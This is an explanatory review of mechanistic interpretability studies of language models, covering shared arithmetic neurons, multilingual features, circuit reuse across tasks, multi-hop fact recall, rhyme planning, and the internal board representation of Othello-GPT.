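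If different formats share neurons for arithmetic, a model that fails in one format might succeed once those neurons are in the right state. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind on three Llama-3 models. The experimenters looked for neurons that apply partial arithmetic rules, like those Nikankin and colleagues had found, in symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. Some neurons were important in all three formats. In the later MLPs, keeping only these neurons preserved most of the models' performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them destroyed it.

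They then took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This fixed more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons fixed almost none. The researchers concluded that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the model using a different circuit for each format.

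But the copied activity may already contain the answer. Suppose a model answers 85 for 47 + 38 in Python but 75 for the same sum in symbols. In the Python run, neurons for "ends in 5" and "between 80 and 90" are active. If researchers copy their activity into the symbolic run, the model will probably write 85 even if it never adds 47 and 38 there. This is a serious possibility because about four-fifths of the rule labels for the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B describe the answer, such as its size or digits, and far fewer describe the numbers to be added.

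The control with random neurons shows that the repair depends on these particular neurons, but that would also be true if they carried the answer. A more useful control copies activity from a successful run of the same operation with different numbers, and the experiment included such runs. Suppose the donor run is 20 + 13. If the shared neurons carry the answer, copying their activity should push the model towards 33. If they only put the model into a state for adding, it should still be able to work out 85 from its own numbers. The 97% figure comes from donor runs with the same numbers, so it fits both explanations.

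A failure to repair the sum with different numbers would favour the explanation that the activity carries the answer, or at least information specific to that sum. It would not show that the formats use different circuits, because neurons for "ends in 5" can be part of a real addition mechanism in all three formats and still supply the answer when researchers copy their activity.

Shan tried to separate the operation from the answer by copying the difference between two states instead of a whole state. The experiment used the numbers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p in Qwen2.5-7B. Shan took the model's activity when it had to give the number before 3 and subtracted its activity when it had to give the number after 3. Adding this difference to the model's activity on a prompt that asks for the letter after "i" should move its answer from "j" towards "h". The answers for 3 were 2 and 4, which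 correspond to "c" and "e", so copying those answers would not produce this result.

The difference had the predicted effect, and worked better than random differences or differences between the wrong operations. But only one of the 36 planned combinations of wording, symbols and operations passed both rounds of testing. Many of the others never reached the causal test because the model didn't do the tasks reliably enough. The result shows that this kind of transfer can happen with one wording in one model. Stepping forwards or backwards by one is also much simpler than adding two-digit numbers.

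### Small overlap and a shared core

An overlap of 0.145 between digits and English words is compatible with a shared circuit that supports nearly all addition in three formats, because the two results measure different things. De Varda and colleagues measured what share of the most important neurons two formats have in common. The Llama-3 experiment tested whether the neurons common to all three formats were enough for addition. If two formats each have 100 important neurons and share only 25, those 25 could still be enough to solve most of the problems.

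The two experiments also examined different layers. De Varda and colleagues ranked neurons from every layer together, so their sets could include neurons that help interpret the wording. The experiment with copied activity kept the attention heads and earlier layers intact and tested only the later MLPs, where the model is already converging on an answer. Differently worded problems could therefore take different routes through the early layers and still reach the same late neurons.

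Some of those late neurons may be shared only because the written answers are the same. A Python expression and a sum in symbols can both have the answer "85", and a neuron that raises the score of "85" helps with both. In the experiment with number words, the solved example was in the same format as the problem, so the models presumably had to answer in words too. English, Spanish and Italian answers begin with different tokens, which would reduce the overlap at the last position even if the models computed the sum in the same way.

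The choice of prompts widens the gap further. The Llama-3 researchers looked for shared neurons only in problems that the models got right. De Varda and colleagues used the models' own answers, right or wrong, and most of the answers to problems written in words were wrong. Their sets for Italian therefore mainly describe what models do when they fail to add. A direct comparison would use only correctly answered problems in both studies, and would count the neurons for reading the question separately from those for adding and for writing the answer.

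## Components shared across languages and tasks

A model uses some of the same neurons for addition problems that are worded differently, but addition is a narrow skill. Researchers have also found many components that a model uses for the same request in different languages, and many that it uses for seemingly unrelated tasks. But some of this sharing may reveal little, because certain components matter for almost everything a model does.

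### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. The missing word was the opposite of "small". The three attribution graphs look very similar. Features for smallness and for opposites, which are active in many languages, activate features for saying something large. Other features detect the language of the text, partly from the opening quotation mark, and help select the word for "large" in that language.

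The researchers then changed three parts of the computation separately:

- **Operation:** They suppressed the "opposite" features and added "synonym" features from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt it was completing.
- **Operand:** They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
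- **Language:** They replaced the features that detect one language with those for another, and the model answered in the second language.

Synonym features from an English prompt can produce a French synonym, which should not happen if the model had a separate circuit for French or had only stored the French phrase. Counts of word sequences cannot explain this result either. The model still has to memorise that "large" is the opposite of "small", since no rule would let it work that out, but it seems able to use one memorised pair in several languages.

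Swapping the operations required activity far above normal. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their normal level, and in all three languages the answer changed only once the features reached about four times that level. The attribution graphs also omit a central step, because they treat attention as fixed, while the "opposite" features seem to affect the "large" features by changing where attention heads attend. The experiment therefore identifies parts that can be exchanged but doesn't explain how the model gets from "small" to "large".

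The amount of sharing depends on how one counts it. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning, which removes features with little influence on the answer. A feature can be active in French without influencing the answer much, so the lower figure is closer to a count of the features that matter in all three languages. It may be too low, because it excludes features that fall just short of the cut-off in one language. Both figures are compatible with a shared core supplemented by features specific to each language.

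Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but that English is the default output. The shared "large" features have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on extra features for producing words in those languages. The features for an English quotation mark work mostly by suppressing other features that would have pushed the answer away from English.

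To test whether sharing extends beyond such short prompts, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations written by Claude, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. Translations shared more features than unrelated paragraphs did, mainly in the middle layers. The first and last layers were much more specific to one language, as one would expect if they mostly handle the input and output of particular words. Sharing was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. This comparison covers far more text than the three prompts, but it shows only that features were active, not that the model used them.

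### Picking the right name

Research on sharing between tasks began with a circuit for a very small problem. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scored "Mary" higher than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. At the time, the researchers believed theirs was the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model end to end.

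The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and works in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. They include induction heads, which here signal a repetition instead of copying the next word.
2. At the end of the sentence, inhibition heads read this signal and turn later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

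The inhibition heads pass on mainly the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. The name-mover heads copy names in general, so the circuit does not store an answer for each pair of names. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring outputs over 95% of the time.

But the circuit uses a shortcut, which is to ignore whichever name appears twice. Wang and colleagues made the model fail by inserting a sentence that repeated the other name. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, the inserted sentence says that Mary had a good day, and the model has to predict who gets a bottle of milk from John. With such insertions, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, compared with only 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. A reader who follows who gives what to whom would not be misled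 by the extra "Mary". Because the circuit works for any names but only for some sentences, it is a heuristic rather than a memorised answer or a general algorithm. The model still got most of the difficult sentences right, and the researchers did not fully explain how.

The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's average gap between the scores of the two names, but it is not the whole mechanism. When the researchers ablated all the name-mover heads, the gap shrank by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. They also searched for and found combinations of heads whose removal had very different effects on the circuit and on the full model. They concentrated on attention heads and left the MLPs in place. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them made the model fail.

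### The same heads in a different task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the name circuit was useful for other tasks. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model, a task about coloured objects. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then end with a question about the pencil's colour. The model always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

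Of the 32 heads that mattered for at least one of the two tasks, 25 mattered for both. In each task, some heads detect a repeated word, such as "pencil", and later heads copy a word from earlier in the text. The tasks differ mainly between these steps, where three inhibition heads mark the word to avoid in the name task, while three other heads gather information from the question and indicate which word to copy in the colour task. When the researchers stopped the colour-task heads from passing on that information, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. The same intervention on random heads from those layers left accuracy at about 50%.

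The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all three colours, which did not help the model. The researchers forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

The researchers had to know which colours were wrong to make this correction, so it was not a way to make the model more capable. Correcting the fourth head alone brought accuracy to 78.1%, which is unsurprising because that head directly lowers the scores of wrong answers. The inhibition heads provide better evidence, because correcting only those three brought accuracy to 81.5% and changed the later copying heads as expected from the name circuit. The copying heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times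 as much to the right answer. The connection between inhibition and copying therefore works in the colour task, even though the model does not use it properly there. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about the question reaches the inhibition heads too late.

### Heads that name the task

In newer models, researchers have found shared attention heads whose output can be read as words. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, converted the output of individual heads into the vocabulary words it favours most. Given the prompt "The antonym of push is", some heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favour words such as "opposite" and "reverse", which describe the task rather than answer it. The researchers call these heads lexical task heads.

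A user can set a task with an instruction, such as "The capital city of Japan is", or with examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of the lexical task heads were shared between the two kinds of prompt. The criterion was fairly loose, since a head qualified if, in at least 10% of the prompts, at least one of the ten words it promoted most was on a list of words describing the task. The analysis also included only prompts that the model answered correctly.

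Patching experiments strengthen the evidence from this overlap. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' activity over many prompts so that it would represent the task rather than any particular answer. They then inserted the average, at adjustable strength, into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Activity from instructions and from examples improved the model's answers by similar amounts. Activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect. The heads accounted for about 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

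These heads tended to activate more weakly on prompts that failed, and boosting them corrected some of the failures. A model can therefore have a mechanism that works for both styles and still answer one wording much worse than another, as happens with sums written in digits and in number words.

Yang and colleagues also found that the same head can produce different outputs for different tasks. Head 25 in layer 16 promotes "cities" when the task is to name a capital, and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. Counting shared heads would register this as reuse of one component, even though the head's output differs between the tasks.

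### Circuits that recur but are not specific

Li and Subramani (2026) made the most demanding check of whether shared components reveal anything about particular tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They tested five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, picking the right name, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard.

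For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked the model's parts by estimated importance and kept the top 10%. Parts that made the top 10% for at least half the examples formed the task's circuit. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and once with single neurons inside the MLPs, then repeated both analyses with a second way of estimating importance.

A useful circuit should be consistent, so that most of the parts that matter for one example matter for others. It should also be specific, so that ablating it harms its own task more than ablating another task's circuit would. Li and Subramani measured the second property as

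specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

Suppose a model's score on addition falls by 60 percentage points when the addition circuit is removed, and by an average of 59 points when one of the other five circuits is removed instead. The gap is then only 1 point, so the addition circuit is hardly more important for addition than the others.

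| Parts | Method | Share of an example's circuit that recurs (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole components | First | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Whole components | Second | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | First | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | Second | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Whole components recur from one example to the next but hardly differ between tasks, whereas the neurons involved do vary by task and few of them recur. Disabling a circuit's components usually did more damage than disabling a random set of the same size and type, so those components do matter, though for most of the tasks rather than just one.

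The two methods also disagreed about which components these were. Their circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 would mean identical circuits. The first method's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so for that method, changing the task altered the circuit less than switching methods did. The components researchers find behind a behaviour may therefore depend heavily on their method.

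The size of the ablations may explain part of the missing specificity. The smallest model has 234 components, so one example's circuit contains about 23. Only 26 of the 234 are MLPs, yet MLPs made up at least 93.5% of the circuits that the first method found in this model and its instruction-trained version. Ablating such a circuit can therefore switch off most of the model's MLPs, which is likely to hurt performance on any task.

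If models combine many partial rules, as they seem to in arithmetic, the important neurons will differ between examples even when the overall method is the same. A neuron that promotes answers between 150 and 180, for example, should matter for some subtractions but not others. The low recurrence of neurons is therefore not necessarily a sign of noise.

### Two readings of the overlap

The shared components might carry out a few general operations, such as finding a relevant word and copying it, that models learn and apply to many tasks. Li and Subramani point out that this could help models generalise, and that overlap counts as a defect in their tests only if one assumes that tasks should have separate circuits.

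The other reading is that whole components are too coarse a unit of comparison. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same MLP while using none of the same neurons. In that case, the overlap is weak evidence about how the model does either task.

Li and Subramani use this to criticise Merullo and colleagues, who took their 78% overlap as evidence of a similar algorithm. Components that nearly every task needs would also produce overlap. The criticism weakens the 78% figure more than the rest of the study. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, whereas most of the components shared by all six tasks in one of Li and Subramani's models were MLPs. They also found that the name circuit shared essentially no heads with a published circuit for comparing numbers. Their intervention changed the copying heads in a way predicted from the name circuit, and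 that prediction could not have been made from a list of shared components.

A decisive experiment would examine the activity inside the shared components. Suppose one MLP is important for both addition and picking names. If it performs the same operation for both, ablating the same directions in its activity should harm both tasks. If it contains two unrelated mechanisms, researchers should be able to damage addition through one set of directions and name-picking through another. As a second test, they could try to patch the operation from one task into another without carrying over the old answer, as was done with the "synonym" features between languages.

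Li and Subramani repeated the study with sparse autoencoder features in one model, Gemma-2-2B, and found that the features were about as specific to tasks as neurons, while whole components showed no specificity. This favours the view that tasks use different parts of the same components. But the features recurred only slightly more than neurons did, so, like neurons, they did not reveal a compact mechanism for each task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, made up of 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. The other two attended to relevant words whatever the task, so they look like general machinery. Nobody has yet established what the 14 MLPs contribute.

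Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and separated the components that both tasks used from those that only one used. For most tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks at least as much as the task they belonged to. Addition was an exception, because ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. So whole components can be specific to a task when the model computes that task in a distinctive way.

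Two tasks may depend on the same heads only because they share the step that writes the answer. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight heads in a Pythia model by measuring its preference between "yes" and "no" on prompts in which only the number and order of two symbols changed. They then asked the model whether more reports supported one claim than its opposite, for example that an item was open or closed. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Li and colleagues say their results do not show whether the heads weigh evidence in both tasks or only help write "yes" and "no". Giving the two tasks different answer words would help distinguish these possibilities, as it did when researchers compared months with plain sums.

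### Whether a circuit carries over to another model

Researchers found nearly all of these circuits in one or a few models, and another model might do the same task differently. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no clear principles for deciding which findings carry over, or even for what "the same circuit" means in two models. Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that if heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of one model link adjectives to nouns, there is no reason to expect heads with the same numbers to do so in another model, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary.

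Trott proposes comparing circuits in five respects:

- what they do
- when they form during training
- which layers they occupy
- how they connect to other components
- how their weights are arranged

Only the first is necessary for two circuits to do the same thing, but agreement in the others would strengthen a claim that the circuits are identical.

Merullo and colleagues found the same basic procedure in GPT-2 Medium as in GPT-2 Small's name circuit. All the circuit's types of attention head were present, but one type behaved differently. In GPT-2 Small, the heads that lower the scores of names attend to both names. In GPT-2 Medium, a single such head attends only to the repeated name, and it was the most important head for separating the two names' scores.

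Trott tested a simpler case, the previous-token heads on which copying depends. He measured attention in four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine versions of each that differed only in their random starting values. In every version, the heads appeared after around 1,000 training steps. In larger models they appeared slightly earlier and grew stronger. Their location varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some versions and in layer 4 in others.

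This test is an easy one because these models share a basic design and training data. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, and did not ablate them to check whether they have the same function in every model. Outside researchers cannot repeat even this test on circuits in commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it requires access to the weights and to several training runs.

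## Combining facts and planning ahead

Finding the opposite of "small" takes one stored association, but many questions need two. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Austin" without writing "Texas" first. It might take both steps internally, or it might have learned that "Austin" tends to follow text like this. A similar question arises with rhyming verse, where the model might pick the rhyming word before it writes the line or only when it reaches the end of the line.

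### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both two-step recall and a shortcut in one attribution graph. On the main path, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features for saying the name of a capital. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" features raise the score of "Austin". On the shortcut, the Dallas features raise the score of "Austin" directly.

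The researchers then suppressed groups of features in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that were not capitals.

In the most informative test, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and noted which features represented California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A stored completion can't explain this answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Later parts of the model seem to produce the capital of whichever state is represented.

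The suppression tests suggest that the "say a capital" features favour Sacramento over Los Angeles and San Francisco, which also appear often with California. The California features themselves might promote "Sacramento" only because the two names often appear together. The lookup also has limits, because some of the places that the researchers swapped in were not US states, and these needed stronger activation to change the answer.

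The shortcut is evidence of a stored association because the mention of Dallas is enough to make the model favour "Austin". Dallas and Austin are both large Texan cities that appear in many of the same texts, so training could strengthen this connection without any sentence about capitals. The same connection could push the model towards "Austin" when the question asks for the state's largest city, which is Houston.

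The two-step path relies on memory too, since no rule leads from Texas to Austin. The more general part is the ability to use the result of one lookup in another. In a 2025 collaboration between several interpretability groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model activates Texas features and then "say Austin" features, and it also has shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. But each graph traces a single prompt, so neither shows how often models combine facts this way.

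### How often two facts combine

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) looked for the first step across many kinds of fact. A prompt might ask for the mother of the singer of "Superstition" without naming Stevie Wonder. The researchers translated the model's internal activity into scores for words, and checked whether the score for the unnamed person rose when they changed the prompt to describe him. In later layers, it rose in about 70% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance, so the effect is real but modest. The result also doesn't show whether the model takes the second step and uses its representation of Stevie Wonder to find his mother.

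Counting correct answers has the opposite problem, because a model can get the answer right without the intermediate step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. The answer is the United States, which a model could guess because Johansson is American, without recalling that she was born in 1984. The study therefore sets aside questions with likely shortcuts and measures

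latent composability = two-step questions answered correctly / two-step questions for which the model knows both facts

The model must not write out the intermediate answer. Suppose it knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 60 correctly, but 20 of those 60 can be answered through a shortcut. Excluding those 20 leaves 40 correct answers out of 80, so its score falls from 60% to 50%.

Another way to avoid shortcuts is to give the model a new fact. If researchers edit a model so that it names a different prime minister, its training text can't have taught it the answers that follow from the change. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) compares several editing methods on such invented facts. One method, ROME, changes the MLP weights where a fact appears to be stored. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 61.5% of direct questions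 about the new facts correctly, but only 17.8% of two-step questions.

### When the first step comes too late

A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, once for each token, so the second lookup must happen in a later layer than the first. Suppose a hypothetical model has 30 layers and can recall capitals only in layers 10 to 20. If it has identified Texas by layer 8, it can then recall Austin. If it identifies Texas only at layer 25, none of the remaining layers can look up the capital. Such a model would answer "Which state is Dallas in?" and "What is the capital of Texas?" correctly but fail the combined question.

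Researchers can test for this by copying the "Texas" activity from a late layer into an earlier one and letting the model continue. If the answer becomes correct, the model had both facts but ran out of layers. The model avoids this problem when it writes out the intermediate answer, because it starts again from its first layer with "Texas" already in the text.

A model could also store the second fact twice, in an early layer for direct questions and in a later one for two-step questions. A reader of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of its Claude 3.5 Haiku study, made the related point about arithmetic that a model that needs the same ability at two stages must have more than one copy of it. Duplicate storage would help explain the failed edits, because changing the early copy would correct the direct answer but leave the two-step answer unchanged. Old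 shortcuts might also survive an edit and continue to make the old answer more likely.

Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for this order. In 100 two-step cases in GPT-2 Large, the attention heads that mainly affected the intermediate answer tended to be in earlier layers than those that mainly affected the final one, though many heads affected both. They also examined in detail one case that linked the video game Crysis 2 to its developer, Crytek, and Crytek to English. To answer the two-step question, the model used components in the middle and late layers that were inactive when the question was about Crytek alone.

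They then edited only the circuit they had found for each two-step question. In GPT-2 XL, this raised accuracy to 64.8% on two-step questions and 73.9% on direct ones. A standard fine-tuning method that used no circuit map reached 42.0% and 52.9%, so much of the improvement over ROME doesn't depend on knowing the circuit.

### Separate parts for recall and reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, claim that recall and reasoning depend on partly separate circuits. They gave a model 30 recall and 30 reasoning questions, and found layers, heads and neurons that were more active on one kind than the other. Disabling the recall parts lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%. Disabling random parts lowered both by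 2%.

The design is good because general damage to the model would not easily explain two selective losses. But with 30 questions of each kind, a drop of 15 percentage points is only four or five questions. The abstract mentions three model families, but the experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion lists the other two as future work. Fartale and colleagues also say that early layers support recall and later layers support reasoning, but the layers they classified most consistently fit this pattern poorly. Of these, only layers 1, 2 and 18 were reasoning layers, and the recall layers ranged from 3 to 25.

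The questions may not separate recall from reasoning either. One reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, but a model can answer this from memory. Other reasoning questions were translation puzzles in languages such as Chickasaw. These puzzles look very different from recall questions such as "What is the capital of France?", so researchers could mistake parts of the model that handle unfamiliar words for parts that reason.

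The Dallas example also makes a strict division between recall and reasoning less plausible, because the reasoning there consists of recalling two facts and passing the result of the first recall to the second. A model might have some components that specialise in passing results on, but disabling the stored facts would also stop the model from reasoning about them.

### "Grab it" and "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A model could write such a line by improvising, choosing each word as it comes and looking for a rhyme only at the end. It could also plan the line by representing a final word in advance and choosing earlier words that lead to it. According to Anthropic's summary, the team had set out to show that the model did not plan.

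The graph suggested that the model planned its rhyme ahead. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These contributed to the choice of "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The "rabbit" features also affected an earlier word in that line by activating features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

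The researchers could also replace the planned word with one that didn't rhyme. When they injected "green" at the line break, a poem about moonlight continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "green" or "rabbit" made the model end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One published line with "rabbit" injected ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word. In the carrot poem, they tried the same kind of intervention at other tokens, but it worked only at the line break.

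This is good evidence against the view that the model only picks a likely next word from the words just before it. The model represented "rabbit" before writing it, and that representation helped determine an earlier word, "like". But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, their tools may have missed the plan, or the model may have improvised. The 70% figure measures what happens when researchers supply the word themselves, so it doesn't show how often the model plans on its own. An injected "green" overrode the rhyme that the model would normally have tried to produce.

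Like the addition graph, the carrot poem is a successful example that researchers selected from one commercial model. It shows that this model can plan a line of verse. Testing whether other models do the same requires experiments on open models.

### Looking for the plan in open models

The broadest of these experiments, by Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, covered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To move a poem from one rhyme to another, they added a vector to the model's activity at a single token near the end of the first line:

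vector = 1.5 × (average activity for the new rhyme − average activity for the old rhyme)

For most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. When steered towards words like "light", Gemma2 9B replaced "where true joy will sing" with "bathed in a golden light", so the words before the rhyme changed too. In another test, the researchers removed the first line and the final word and had each model complete the rest. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

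Whether steering is evidence of planning depends on which token is changed. Steering worked consistently at the last word of the first line, but the second line has to rhyme with that word. A model that didn't plan ahead would still attend to the word when producing the rhyme, so changing the word's representation would change the rhyme anyway. The line break is a better place to test for planning because it has no sound of its own.

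Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in three families of open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used this information. When the researchers patched activity from a poem with another rhyme into its line break at layer 33, the model produced that poem's rhyme in 63% of lines, though the rate varied considerably between the five pairs of poems. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect, while patching the last word worked well.

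In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads around layers 28 to 30 carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Patching only that route produced the other rhyme in 57% of lines. This matches part of the Claude result. It shows that the model stores something about the rhyme at the line break. It doesn't show that the model has already chosen a word, or that the choice shapes the rest of the line.

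Smaller models do not seem to use the line break for rhyming. Jacopin injected features for words such as "around" at the line break in models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters (*Planning or Improvisation?*, 2026). In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, but the line still ended in the poem's original rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out".

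Jacopin had looked for features that promote particular words, so he could have missed features that represent a plan. To rule this out, he replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. He calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably far larger.

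### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a plan must cause the model both to write the later word (forward planning) and to prepare for that word (backward planning). A model that represents "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas" isn't planning backward if it would have written "is" next without that representation.

Their simplest test requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the word after it will be "accountant". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" that were active before the article, and switching off such features made it less likely to write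 "an". Boosting them fivefold corrected many of the cases it had got wrong. These features had much less effect when the researchers held the model's other features fixed, so they work largely through intermediate features such as "say an".

The same models planned much less in couplets. The larger ones found a rhyme around half the time or slightly more, mostly by a method close to improvisation. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching end cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words had. By the two-part definition, this is forward planning with little sign of backward planning.

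Hanna and Ameisen found some exceptions in the larger models, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night". They think models learn to plan one task at a time, starting with common tasks where planning most reduces prediction error, rather than using a single planning circuit for all of them. Ordinary training may also do little to teach planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the model never has to finish a sentence it started badly.

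## Internal models of a game board, a map and a story

To follow a game, a route or a story, a model has to keep track of a whole situation as the text changes it. This requires more than ending a line of verse with "rabbit", for which the model only has to keep one word in mind. For example, after "Ana puts the keys in the drawer. Ben moves them to the shelf. Ana moves them back," the keys are in the drawer, although the last place named is the shelf. A model that only looked for the most recently named place would wrongly answer "the shelf".

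If a model tracks where the keys are in a story, it has an internal state that matches their location, changes when someone moves them, and affects what the model writes. Researchers often call this a world model, but their tests for it establish different things. A state is decodable if a probe can read it from the model's activity. The model uses the state if editing it changes the output to fit the edited situation. The state is coherent if the model treats different histories alike when they lead to the same situation, and still gives correct output when conditions change. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another.

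### A board the network never saw

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network received each move as one of 60 tokens, such as "C5", with one token for each square that is empty at the start. It received no description of the board or the rules, such as that C4 is next to C5 or that discs change colour.

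One version of the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases and the second's in 5.17%, while an untrained network's was illegal in 93.29%. To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it could not have seen was only 0.02%.

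The network could still have been relying on regularities in the move lists, so the researchers checked whether it represented the board internally. They trained probes to identify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activity. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe built as a small neural network got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. This left some doubt, because a more powerful probe can work out more of the board itself instead of reading it from the network.

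Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the current player, and its colour only indirectly. Because the players alternate, the same direction means black on one turn and white on the next, so a single linear probe for black can't work on both. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for probes for black, white and empty.

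Both teams then edited the internal board. Suppose a row has an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If researchers turn the white disc black in the network's activity but leave the list of moves unchanged, Black has nothing left to trap in that row, so the network should stop predicting the move unless another line makes it legal.

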